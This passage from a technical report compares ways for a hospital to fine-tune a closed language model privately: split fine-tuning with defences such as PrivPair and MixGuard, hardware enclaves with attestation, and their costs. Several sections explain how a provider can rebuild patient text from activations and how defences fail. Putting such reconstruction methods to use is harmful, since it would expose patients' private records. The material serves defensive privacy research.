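A reconstruction can reveal important details even when its ROUGE-L score is low. If the provider reconstructs "discharged on 5 mg of apixaban" as "continue 5 mg apixaban once every morning", it has learned the drug and the dose. The longest common subsequence is "5 mg apixaban", so the score is only 2 × 3 / (6 + 7), or 46. The reconstruction "discharged on 10 mg of warfarin" scores 67 with both details wrong. A hospital would need to know how often the provider correctly recovers names, diagnoses and drugs, which Shi and colleagues don't measure.

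A provider might also get better results against this defence by rounding its own public examples in the same way and training the decoder on those. Each rounded activation in OPT-1.3B still has 2,048 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, which is far more than needed to distinguish 50,000 tokens. Shi and colleagues don't say whether their attacker trained its decoder on rounded examples.

Chen, Qin and colleagues found that adapting the attack to random noise made a large difference. At one noise level, an ordinary decoder scored 32 and one trained on noisy activations scored 55. Adding gradient information raised the score to 76. At the highest noise level they tested, the attack still scored 56, although the tuned Llama 2 model was close to useless, with a perplexity of 269.

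Jin and colleagues explain why noise works so badly for language models. In their set-up, the hospital regularly sends its updated layers to the provider, and they assume that the provider knows the current version at every step. The provider can therefore pass the hospital's activations through the middle layers and the current last layers to get the predicted next tokens. On mental-health conversations, this alone recovered 65% to 71% of the text by ROUGE-1, a score that counts shared words regardless of order. Training to improve the model's next-token predictions also improves the provider's predictions of the hospital's text, and noise strong enough to prevent this also disrupts the training.

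In Jin and colleagues' tests, adding noise to Llama-3.1-8B's activations left it slightly worse at the banking task than before tuning (52.5% compared with 54.3%), and the BiSR attack still scored 97%. NoPeek, the method from which Shi and colleagues adapted their decorrelation penalty, reduced the model's accuracy to zero, and BiSR again scored 97%. Jin and colleagues didn't test the adapted version, which measures distances differently, and they gave their attacker the hospital's current layers. But their results differ enough from GuardedTuning's that other groups need to test decorrelation before a hospital relies on it.

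### Scrambling the activations and restoring them

Noise and decorrelation ask the same activations to hide the text and to remain useful for training. PrivPair, the defence that Jin and colleagues proposed in September 2026, separates these jobs. The hospital adds two small networks, W₁ and W₂, and keeps both secret:

1. The hospital computes a as usual, and W₁ changes it to a′ = a + h₁(a), where h₁ is the part that W₁ learns.
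2. The provider runs its frozen middle layers on a′ and returns b′.
3. W₂ uses b′ and the difference a′ − a to estimate b, the result that the provider would have returned for the original activations.
4. The hospital continues through A₂ with this estimate.

Before fine-tuning, the hospital trains the two networks together on public text. W₁ learns to make b′ unlike b and to make the predictions the provider could read from b′ less accurate, but only in ways W₂ can undo. W₂ learns to restore both b and the predictions made from it. The hospital briefly repeats this training from time to time because A₁ and A₂ keep changing.

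Without a defence, BiSR had ROUGE-1 scores of 95% to 100% on the three datasets. PrivPair cut these scores to between 0% and 27%, with the highest on the mental-health conversations. With PrivPair, accuracy on the two classification tasks ranged from 4.5 points below to 0.9 points above that of undefended split tuning. PrivPair achieved 68% to 91% of the gain from fine-tuning the whole model.

These privacy results depend on the attacker not having learned to decode scrambled activations. Jin and colleagues used a decoder trained on unscrambled activations. They reasoned that the provider can't produce scrambled examples to train on because W₁ never leaves the hospital. But training W₁ and W₂ seems to give the provider such examples, because it involves running public text through the model with and without scrambling, and the provider holds the middle layers. Unless the hospital has another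 way to run those layers, the provider receives both scrambled and unscrambled activations for the same text and could train a decoder on the pairs.

PrivPair also leaves the finished model with the provider, and Jin and colleagues intend the model to run without W₁ and W₂. If the hospital used it that way, the provider would see every new patient's details, as in offsite tuning.

*The Art of Mixology* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes MixGuard, a method that hides each record among other texts. The hospital inserts secret random tokens into the record and uses secret matrices to blend its activations with those of several unrelated texts. The provider processes the blends, and the hospital approximately separates the results. A small network trained on public data corrects the remaining error. On school maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.5% with MixGuard and 46.9% with ordinary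 training, while a trained decoder's score for rebuilding the text fell from 76 to 4.

They also tested BiSR, but their version seems weak. It scored only 42 on the undefended model, although BiSR is supposed to start from the decoder's draft and improve it. Its low scores against MixGuard are therefore weaker evidence that MixGuard works. Chen, Gao and colleagues do report that MixGuard withstood attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, a more demanding test than most of its competitors have faced.

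None of these results proves that the user's data stays secret. Computing on encrypted data could give much stronger assurance, but Chen, Gao and colleagues consider it impractical for split training of large language models.

### Protecting the letters as well as the notes

A hospital that runs the finished model in split form exposes two texts, the patient's notes and the letter the model writes. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on both that needs no gradients. The provider gets a first draft of the letter by running its own output through the original last layers, and a first draft of the notes from a decoder trained on just 50 sample texts. It then refines the whole sequence in blocks of 50 tokens, which keeps the attack accurate on long texts.

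Gu and colleagues measured the rebuilt text with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on short runs of words that two texts share. On medical questions and answers, the attack scored 0.80 to 0.90 without a defence and 0.68 to 0.85 when noise was added to the activations.

An earlier defence, DualGuard, tries to move the hospital's layers away from the versions the provider knows. According to *CommuteProp* (2026), the hospital first trains its outer layers with a small network in place of the provider's middle layers. It then freezes the first layers and penalises the last ones for drifting back towards their original weights. Gu and colleagues found that the provider's real middle layers can still cause the last layers to drift back during the main training, and their attack scored 0.31 to 0.50.

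Their own defence, ADMI, includes the real middle layers in the first stage but sends no gradients to the provider. In the main stage, it also passes the activations through a random bottleneck, with a penalty for carrying information about the text. This reduced the attack's score on the medical questions to between 0.01 and 0.07, while answer quality stayed about the same. The results were less consistent on general instructions, where one model's answer quality fell by 30% and the attack on another still scored 0.27. ADMI also adds computation, which could be a problem when someone is waiting for a letter.

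All these experiments assume a provider that follows the protocol and only studies what it receives. A dishonest provider could send back false gradients that train the hospital's first layers to produce activations it can easily decode. Liu and colleagues describe a check in which the hospital occasionally submits examples with random labels and looks for gradients that don't respond as expected, and a counter-attack in which the provider spots those examples by their unusually high loss and returns genuine gradients for them. Researchers developed both mainly for smaller, non-language models. The gradient-free design avoids this problem because the hospital never updates its first layers, but it had the lowest accuracy of the GuardedTuning designs.

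## How does fine-tuning inside a hardware enclave work?

Split fine-tuning exposes the hospital's text because the provider's machines receive activations that the provider can read. In an enclave, a machine can train the real model on the real records without the machine's owner being able to read either. The hospital and the provider then have less need to hide things from each other, but both must trust the chipmakers and the code that runs inside the enclave.

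### What the hardware protects

Encrypting files on a disk or in transit is routine, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them in memory to use them. Anyone who controls the operating system can then read them. On a cloud server, so can anyone who controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones for different customers.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that protect a virtual machine's memory from the people who run the host machine. The processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never have, and decrypts the contents only for its own use. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) describes the Intel and AMD versions as relying on similar mechanisms.

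An older Intel feature, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. This leaves less software to trust, but SGX is harder to use with complicated programs, such as the software for training language models. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to work with. With TDX, however, the hospital and the provider have to trust the entire operating system inside the virtual machine.

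Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory lies outside the CPU's encryption. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the enclave to its GPUs but requires a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP. When the training program sends a batch of records to the GPU, the CPU encrypts the batch and places it in memory that the host can see. The GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. Commands to the GPU and traffic between GPUs are also encrypted.

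| Where the weights and records are | What keeps others out |
|---|---|
| On disk or crossing the internet | Ordinary encryption, with keys that the provider and the hospital hold |
| In the CPU's memory | Encryption by the CPU |
| Between the CPU and a GPU | Encryption at each end |
| In a GPU's memory | Isolation from the host, and encryption by some accounts |
| Between GPUs in the same machine | Encryption of NVIDIA's NVLink connections |
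| Inside the processors during a calculation | Isolation only, because the numbers have to be readable |

Accounts differ on how GPUs protect their own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted there. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the slightly older H100 and H200 as isolating GPU memory and encrypting the connection to the CPU. Isolation is enough to stop a curious administrator, but a provider sending its weights to someone else's building would want to know whether the chips there encrypt their memory or only isolate it.

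Some insiders can still get inside the enclave. Many clouds manage their machines with a system called Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command session in a running confidential virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues therefore release keys only to a specific program that their system has checked, not to the whole virtual machine. They also disable the functions that copy a program's memory to a file. The machine's owner can always switch it off, and an enclave cannot fix bugs in the training program.

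### Proving which code is running

Before the hospital sends its key to a remote machine, it needs evidence that the machine is a real enclave running the right program. Attestation provides this evidence with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character gives a completely different one.

As the enclave starts, the hardware records hashes of the software loaded into it. The CPU then produces a report containing these hashes, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone with the manufacturer's public certificates can check the signature and compare the hashes with the expected ones.

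The GPU goes through its own check, which Schambach and colleagues set out for NVIDIA's H100 generation:

1. The checking program sends the GPU a fresh random number.
2. The GPU returns a report that includes this number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. It signs the report with a key that it created when it started up.
3. A permanent identity key built into the chip vouches for the start-up key. The checking program follows the chain of certificates back to NVIDIA and makes sure that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them.
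4. It compares the GPU's measurements with the values that NVIDIA publishes for genuine firmware and drivers.

An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the approved training code copies every record into a log that the provider can read, it will still pass attestation. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved hash. The hospital could do this itself or pay an auditor whom the provider also accepts. A provider that considers its training code a trade secret might prefer the auditor.

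### A job from start to finish

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a model owner can release a decryption key to an enclave that will run its model. Fine-tuning can use the same procedure twice, because the hospital has a key to release as well. A job might go like this:

1. The hospital and the provider agree on a training program, the settings that the hospital can choose, and the files that may leave the enclave. Each of them records the program's hash.
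2. The provider encrypts its weights and the hospital encrypts its notes and letters. Both upload the files to the machine's operator, who can store them but not read them.
3. The enclave starts. The hardware measures the firmware, the firmware measures the operating system, and a component of the operating system measures the training program.
4. The enclave sends its CPU and GPU reports to two key servers, one belonging to the provider and the other to the hospital.
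5. The provider's server checks the reports and releases the key to the weights. The hospital's server makes the same checks and releases the key to the records. Both send their keys over a connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The program decrypts the files in protected memory and fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, for example with LoRA.
7. It encrypts the finished adapter for whoever is allowed to have it, writes out the agreed statistics, and shuts down.

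Neither side can start the job alone. Changing the program after step 1 would change its hash, so both servers would withhold their keys. EnclaveX, built by Schambach and colleagues, replaces the separate key servers with one service that runs in its own enclave. Users attest that service before giving it their secrets and the rules for releasing them.

The hospital's privacy after fine-tuning depends on how the adapter is handled. If the provider receives the adapter in readable form, it has a file trained on the hospital's records and can run the tuned model on ordinary machines, where it will see every new patient's notes. The hospital could instead require the enclave to encrypt the adapter with a key that only another approved enclave can obtain. That second enclave would run the tuned model, and the provider would see neither the training records nor the new patients' notes.

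It may also be unclear who owns the fine-tuned model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that an organisation that fine-tunes a base model on its own data may count as the model's owner. In this case the provider would own the base weights and the hospital might own the adapter, and an enclave running the finished model would need keys from both.

The provider has to make sure that the adapter file doesn't carry any of the model's weights out of the enclave. Limiting the file's size helps. GPT-3's LoRA file is a ten-thousandth of the size of the full model, so even a malicious program that filled the whole file with stolen weights would need 10,000 jobs to copy the model. An approved program should put only the matrices it trained in the file.

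### The same calculation with fewer freedoms

The tuned model should be as good as one from ordinary fine-tuning, because the processors decrypt the numbers before multiplying them and so do the same arithmetic. The adapter isn't trained against an emulator that only approximates the model, and no noise is added to the activations. The user can train LoRA matrices on every layer, or change all the weights if there is enough memory.

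This conclusion comes from how the hardware works. Asad and Grunseid trained models in and out of confidential mode, but they compared only speed, not the quality of the results. Small differences are possible because confidential mode blocks one method of combining numbers from several GPUs, so some programs have to use another. Adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits through rounding. The same thing happens when someone moves a training job between ordinary machines, and it is no reason to expect a worse model.

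The hospital loses some freedom over the training. It can't run arbitrary code with access to the provider's weights, because a few lines could copy them to a file. The provider might approve one fixed program with a few adjustable settings, as in most hosted services. It could also run a more flexible service like Tinker in the enclave. The hospital's own program would then send commands such as "forward-backward" over an encrypted connection, without direct access to the weights.

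Diagnosing a failed job is also harder. The hospital might see the loss after each step and the letters the model writes from held-out notes, but not the checkpoints. The provider's engineers can't open the records to look for a badly formatted example. NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off the detailed tools for timing and tracing work on the GPU, because their readings could leak protected information.

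Memory used to be the most obvious limit. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that running a whole fine-tuning job in an enclave is impractical for large models. Training needs memory for gradients, activations and optimiser state as well as the weights, and developers usually spread large models over several GPUs or machines.

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, trained a dense model with 41 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion inside a single enclave with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. In their recommended setup, training was 10–13% slower than without protection. Confidential mode reserved only 700 megabytes of the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each GPU. Together, the eight GPUs have about 1.46 terabytes, more than Hu and colleagues needed to fully fine-tune GPT-3.

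A model with a trillion weights would still be too big at two bytes per weight, since the weights alone would fill 2 terabytes. Spreading the job over several machines is awkward on this generation of hardware because a GPU in confidential mode can't exchange data directly with the network card, so everything has to pass through the CPU's slower encrypted channel. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system partly solves this. NVIDIA says it joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain.

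### Where to put the enclave

The machine could be in the provider's data centre, in a third party's cloud, or at the hospital. In each case, both sides have to trust the chipmakers and the approved code. Who else they have to trust depends on who has physical access to the machine.

| Location | Whom else the hospital must trust | Whom else the provider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's data centre | The provider's staff not to tamper with the hardware | Nobody new |
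| A neutral cloud | The cloud's staff not to tamper with the hardware, for themselves or for the provider | The same staff, for the same reasons |
| The hospital | Nobody new, if it controls what leaves its network | The hospital and everyone with access to its machine room |

When the enclave runs in the provider's own data centre, it protects the hospital's data but adds little protection for the weights, which the provider already has. This arrangement is the easiest for a company that offers hosted fine-tuning to adopt, because it keeps its buildings, machines and staff. However, the hospital has to rely on the hardware to keep its data from the provider, which owns that hardware.

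A neutral cloud makes it less likely that one side controls the machine and also wants the other's secrets. Whether a cloud is neutral depends on the model. Google Cloud would be a third party for a model from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, but not for Google's own Gemini. The cloud operator also faces a risk, which NVIDIA includes in its account of mutual distrust. It has to accept encrypted programs that it can't inspect, and one of them might try to break out into the rest of its system.

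If the enclave runs on the hospital's premises, the records never leave the building. The hospital can't read encrypted traffic leaving the enclave, but it can block that traffic, and it can disconnect the machine from the internet after the machine has received the keys. The provider then bears the risk, because it has to send its most valuable asset, the model weights, to a customer that can attack the machine in private for as long as it likes.

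NVIDIA now offers a mode called Confidential Bare Metal, intended to make model providers more comfortable with machines they don't own. The provider takes over a dedicated machine, runs its own software on it without the infrastructure owner's hypervisor, and verifies the environment itself. This protects the provider from the hospital's administrators. The hospital would still want to either check the provider's software before entering patient data or keep the machine off the internet.

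A related draft standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, would let a provider specify in advance which hardware may open its weights. The company OPAQUE published it in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) says the standard's public demonstration used made-up attestation evidence instead of reports from real chips.

### Protecting only some of the layers

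Before GPUs had a confidential mode, running a model in an enclave meant running it on a CPU, which was slow. Researchers therefore designed partial shielding, in which the enclave runs the most sensitive layers or steps and an ordinary GPU does the rest. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites three systems that combine enclaves with GPUs. *GINN* checks that the GPU trained the network correctly, *DarKnight* adds privacy, and *Phantom* disguises the model.

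One common technique hides the numbers that the enclave sends out. Suppose the GPU has a weight matrix W and the enclave needs Wx without revealing x. The enclave adds a list of secret random numbers, r, and sends the total. The GPU multiplies it by W and sends back the result, from which the enclave subtracts Wr:

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

If W is 2, x is 3 and r is 10, the GPU receives 13 and returns 26. The enclave subtracts Wr, which is 20, and gets the correct answer, 6. It has to compute Wr beforehand, which is easier if W never changes, so the frozen matrices in LoRA suit this method well. The small trained matrices would stay inside the enclave. The enclave would also have to do the steps that aren't simple multiplication and addition, because the random numbers don't cancel out of those.

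The technique hides the hospital's data, but the GPU needs W in readable form, so what is exposed depends on where the machine is. In the provider's data centre this does no harm, because the provider already knows W. But if the enclave sent out its activations without hiding them, the provider could try the same reconstruction attacks as in split fine-tuning, with the enclave in place of the hospital's computer.

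Exposing W at the hospital gives the hospital part of the model. The provider could keep a few important layers in the enclave or scramble the exposed ones, but the hospital might still recover what was hidden. Confidential GPUs have removed much of the reason to take that risk, at least for models that fit on one machine.

Jin and colleagues reduce the enclave's work in a different way with their system, AFTune. The provider trains the whole model on ordinary GPUs, and an enclave later checks samples of the work:

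1. The provider divides the job into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. A block might contain 4 layers and 3 steps.
2. During training, it saves the numbers at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the hospital. It can't change the saved numbers later without the hashes ceasing to match.
3. When training is over, the hospital picks blocks at random. A CPU enclave on the provider's side repeats the calculations in those blocks and reports whether they agree, without revealing any weights.

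If the provider falsified 5% of the blocks, a check of 60 random blocks would catch it about 95% of the time. A single false block in a job of 10,000 would escape the same check more than 99% of the time, and one false block might be enough to insert altered weights. AFTune also doesn't hide the hospital's records from the provider, which reads them throughout. It can show that the provider did the job it was paid for, but the other designs address a different problem.

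### What companies offer in late 2026

Companies already use enclaves to run finished models. In September 2026, Cohere added them to Model Vault, its service for customers who want a dedicated copy of its models. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the service combines TDX or SEV-SNP with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, at no extra charge. Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report and that neither it nor the cloud operator can see the customer's data. It plans to publish the software so that auditors can check for hidden logging. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts.

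According to NVIDIA, Apple plans to use NVIDIA's confidential GPUs in Google Cloud to expand Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for Apple's phones and computers. Google Cloud's *how it works* explains that customers can run Gemini on their own premises, in confidential virtual machines on Google-certified hardware. A version for Dell servers was in preview in May 2026. Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Gemini model. NVIDIA announced at the same time that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to customers' Dell machines with the same protection.

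Some owners of closed models let their weights run on hardware in other people's buildings through these services, but this isn't evidence that they would let customers train those weights. Running a model needs one program, which the provider wrote and controls, and it outputs only an answer. Training also produces an adapter, and the provider has to decide who may keep it and where it may run.

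Companies that sell confidential computing for training mostly rent out protected machines. Google Cloud advertises its Confidential G4 machines for fine-tuning as well as inference. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October launch of Confidential Bare Metal, lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale among the other clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing. The hospital could rent one of these machines and fine-tune an open-weight model on it without showing its records to the cloud. To use a closed model, it would first need the provider to send encrypted weights.

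NVIDIA has described a marketplace that comes closer to the full arrangement. The customer leases a pre-trained model and chooses its own data, and the system picks suitable machines from a confidential cloud. A controller inside each enclave checks the order and downloads the files, then a training program fine-tunes the model. The design allows for model owners who don't want to give their models away, but that doesn't mean any leading developer has listed a model there.

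Research systems haven't filled the gap either. Schambach and colleagues present EnclaveX as suitable for training and fine-tuning, but they tested it only by running Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. They also skipped part of the attestation. The standard software couldn't verify signatures from their pre-production Intel machine, and they ignored some GPU measurements that their checking program didn't recognise. Asad and Grunseid did train models in an enclave, but they used their own models and didn't measure attestation or test whether the protection held.

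No leading provider appears to sell fine-tuning of a closed model inside an enclave. The nearest candidate is Gemini running on customers' premises. When NVIDIA announced that its Blackwell chips would support this, it said that "user prompts and fine-tuning data remain protected". However, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* mentions protecting model weights and prompts but not tuning data. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI has also announced models for customers' own Dell hardware, and notes that Anthropic was missing from the list. An announcement that a model will run on a customer's machine does not necessarily mean that the customer will be able to train it there.

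## What do these designs cost in computing, time and network traffic?

Offsite tuning can be faster for the user than ordinary fine-tuning, because the emulator has fewer layers than the full model. Split fine-tuning and enclaves use the full model, so they can't save computing this way. Split fine-tuning also adds network traffic, and an enclave slows the hardware down.

### Training against an emulator

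Xiao and colleagues measured speed and memory on one NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, training on one 512-token text at a time.

| Method | GPT2-XL, tokens per second | GPT2-XL, memory | OPT-1.3B, tokens per second | OPT-1.3B, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 957 | 39.9 GB | 1,316 | 30.5 GB |
| LoRA on the full model | 1,992 | 17.1 GB | 3,379 | 12.5 GB |
| Offsite tuning | 4,905 | 9.0 GB | 5,207 | 9.3 GB |
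| Offsite tuning with LoRA | 6,257 | 7.2 GB | 8,525 | 6.2 GB |

The paper's headline result is that offsite tuning is 6.5 times faster than full fine-tuning and uses 5.6 times less memory. This compares the last row for GPT2-XL with the first, so it includes the benefit of LoRA, which anyone with the full weights could also use. Compared with ordinary LoRA, offsite tuning with LoRA is 3.1 times faster on GPT2-XL and uses 2.4 times less memory. On OPT-1.3B, it is 2.5 times faster and uses half the memory. Training on one million tokens with GPT2-XL would take about 17 minutes with full fine-tuning, 8 minutes with LoRA, and just under 3 minutes with offsite tuning and LoRA.

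Most of the gain over LoRA comes from running fewer layers. The user's version has 20 layers instead of 48 for GPT2-XL, and 12 instead of 24 for OPT-1.3B.

These savings would be smaller with the later emulators, which are larger. ScaleOT keeps three-quarters of the original layers by default, and GradOT keeps about 60% of the frozen weights. Judging by size alone, neither would make training three times faster than LoRA.

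Even a small emulator of a very large model needs a lot of memory. Xiao and colleagues found that about a third of the middle layers was enough, but they acknowledge that this is still huge for GPT-3. A third of GPT-3's 350 gigabytes is about 117 gigabytes, before counting gradients and activations. The hospital couldn't fit that on a single H100, a data-centre GPU that has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs around $30,000.

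### Building the emulator

The provider can drop layers at almost no cost. Distilling the emulator afterwards is the expensive part.

A rough estimate for GPT-3 shows the scale. Running a model forwards takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass takes about four more. Distillation runs the full model forwards and a third-size emulator in both directions:

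2 × 175 billion + 6 × 58 billion ≈ 700 billion operations per token

Pre-training took about 6 × 175 billion, or 1,050 billion operations per token, over 300 billion tokens. The thirtieth of the Pile that Xiao and colleagues used for distillation is roughly 10 billion tokens. The same amount of text would therefore cost the provider

(700 × 10) / (1,050 × 300) ≈ 2%

of the original training. They put the cost of training GPT-3 at more than $4 million, so the emulator would cost somewhere around $90,000.

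The provider pays this once for each base model and can spread it over all its customers. The sum is modest for a large developer but too much for many researchers. Xiao and colleagues couldn't afford to distil emulators even for their models of around 7 billion weights. GradOT avoids distillation but shifts some of the computing to the user, who has to run a larger emulator.

### How much data a split model sends

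In a U-shaped split, four lists of numbers cross the network for every training token: activations in both directions, then gradients in both directions. Suppose the model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, as many models with around 7 billion weights do, and each number takes 2 bytes. For one million tokens, each crossing carries

1,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.2 GB

so the four crossings carry about 33 GB. A connection of 1 gigabit per second moves 0.125 GB each second and would take about 4.4 minutes. Most such connections can send and receive at the same time, so the two sides could save up to half of this by keeping several batches in progress at once.

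The text itself would take up about 4 megabytes, so split fine-tuning sends roughly 8,000 times as much data as uploading the records to a hosted service would.

For many jobs this is still manageable. With 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each and three passes through the data, the hospital would exchange 49 GB, which takes six or seven minutes at 1 gigabit per second. With 10,000 examples it would exchange almost a terabyte, which takes just over two hours at the same speed and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second.

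In Shi and colleagues' tests of split and offsite tuning, PIQA (a set of questions about everyday physical tasks) produced far more total traffic than the other three sets.

| Design | OPT-1.3B, three smaller sets | OPT-1.3B, PIQA | OPT-6.7B, three smaller sets | OPT-6.7B, PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split tuning, no defence | 13.3–15.2 GB | 326.1 GB | 29.8–33.6 GB | 655.5 GB |
| Online | 4.1–4.6 GB | 85.7 GB | 11.4–12.4 GB | 172.5 GB |
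| Gradient-free | 2.5–2.7 GB | 42.8 GB | 8.2–8.7 GB | 88.7 GB |
| Offsite tuning | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 21.8 GB | 21.8 GB |
| Offline | 2.6 GB | 2.6 GB | 16.8 GB | 16.8 GB |

The undefended totals for PIQA agree with the calculation above. If each number takes 4 bytes, both models' totals correspond to about 10 million tokens. The online design rounds nearly all of these numbers to 1 byte, which is why it cut PIQA's traffic by 73.7%. A system that already used 2 bytes per number would cut its traffic by only about half.

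Offsite tuning sends the same amount however much data the user has, but that amount grows with the model. On OPT-6.7B, the online design sent less than offsite tuning on three of the four question sets. A larger model could favour splitting more. GPT-3 represents each token with 12,288 numbers, so a U-shaped split would exchange about 98 GB per million tokens, while an emulator a third of its size would be a 117 GB download. The user's share of the split model would also be much smaller than the emulator, at about 15 GB for four of GPT-3's 96 layers.

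### Waiting for each reply

The delay depends on how long messages take to travel as well as on the volume of data. Each U-shaped training step has two round trips, so if a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, each step is delayed by 40 milliseconds. Training on one million tokens in batches of 8,000 takes 125 steps, which adds 5 seconds in total, a small delay compared with the 4.4 minutes needed to move the data. A user with little memory might train on 500 tokens at a time, which would increase the added delay to 80 seconds.

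When the finished model writes a letter, each new token requires transferring only about 16 kilobytes of activations, but the model can't start the next token until the reply arrives. A 500-token letter would spend 10 seconds waiting on the network, in addition to the computing time. If the provider were on another continent, with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the network wait would be 50 seconds. Training traffic occurs only once, but the hospital's doctors would wait like this for every letter.

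### Fitting the split to weak machines

The user's computer can also hold up a split job. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HSplitLoRA*, designed a system for several users who train one model together on machines with different amounts of memory. It adjusts both the point at which the model splits and the size of the LoRA matrices:

1. It scores each weight matrix by how much the matrix matters to training and how much memory it would take to tune. The score is Σ|w × g| / C, where w is each weight, g is its gradient and C is the memory needed.
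2. For each possible split point, every machine gives LoRA matrices to its highest-scoring weights first. It chooses the largest rank, up to 32, that fits in its remaining memory.
3. The system picks the split point with the highest average scores on the two sides. It checks again during training, because both the scores and the free memory can change.

Dividing by memory favours improvements that need little memory. A matrix with a total of 6 that needs 3 GB scores 2, while one with a total of 5 that needs 1 GB scores 5 and goes first.

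The test used five Jetsons, small computers often built into robots and other devices, and a server with a 75 GB memory limit to train LLaMA-2-7B to write restaurant descriptions. With a 20 GB memory limit on each Jetson, HSplitLoRA's BLEU score was 68.1 out of 100, and a system with a fixed split scored 66.5. When the limits varied between 5 and 20 GB, HSplitLoRA scored 68.0 and the fixed-split system scored 65.4.

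With equal memory, HSplitLoRA also finished training 1.5 times faster than the fixed split and 1.3 times faster than ordinary LoRA on a central server. Lin and colleagues attribute the second speedup to the way their system chooses which weights to train. Splitting can't explain it, since the central server had the whole model and all the data.

A hospital couldn't use HSplitLoRA unchanged, because the server needs the labels. To keep them private, the hospital would also have to hold the model's last layers, which would use some of the memory that HSplitLoRA is designed to save.

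### Running a finished model in an enclave

Enclaves avoid most of this traffic, but benchmark results differ on how much enclaves slow a model down. Two more studies cover inference (running a finished model). *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used a confidential machine rented from Google Cloud. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine that kept swapping three models in and out of one GPU. All the results below are for a single GPU.

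| Study | GPU | Model | Effect of confidential mode on throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1% lower or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid, stock software | B200 | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% lower |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B; Qwen3-30B | 15% lower; 17% lower |
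| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | "Overhead" of 35–63% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights | 31–41% lower |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the percentages were calculated. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, dividing by the slower speed, while the table's figures divide by the normal speed. Schambach and colleagues also found that the delay between tokens rose by 35–74%, which would normally mean that throughput fell by 26–42%, less than their "overhead" suggests.

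Software accounts for much of the rest. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode barely affects the GPU's calculations but adds about 12 microseconds to each command from the CPU. In one test, vLLM, a common program, sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. The delay matters less when the GPU handles many requests in one step, because the step takes longer while the number of commands stays about the same. Software can also reduce the delay by recording a series of commands and replaying it with a single command.

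Confidential mode also makes the stock software wait for each copy to finish, whereas normally the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU collects the previous one. This waiting caused the 34–39% loss. Asad and Grunseid removed it by moving the copying to a separate worker.

These fixed delays would be prominent in the EnclaveX test because Schambach and colleagues ran a small model, stored at 8 bits per weight, on a fast GPU, so each step was short. Their overhead fell as they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 64. But this doesn't explain why Chrapek and colleagues lost so little with a model of similar size on vLLM. The lowest figures also come from employees of Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, using software they had partly modified, so a hospital can't assume that a rented machine will match them. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra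 capacity at first, then testing with the real workload.

Swapping models is slow because the weights have to cross the encrypted link between the CPU and the GPU, which in one of Asad and Grunseid's tests carried 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6. A provider with many customers could keep one base model on the GPU and swap only each customer's LoRA file, which is thousands of times smaller.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows it further. Asad and Grunseid ran a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights and found that it lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight when writing answers of 2,048 tokens. On eight GPUs, with 1,024 tokens of input and 512 of output, which is closer to a discharge letter, the loss was 10%. Reading the input requires heavy traffic between the GPUs, and the resulting delay takes up a larger share of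 the total time when the answer is short.

### Training in an enclave

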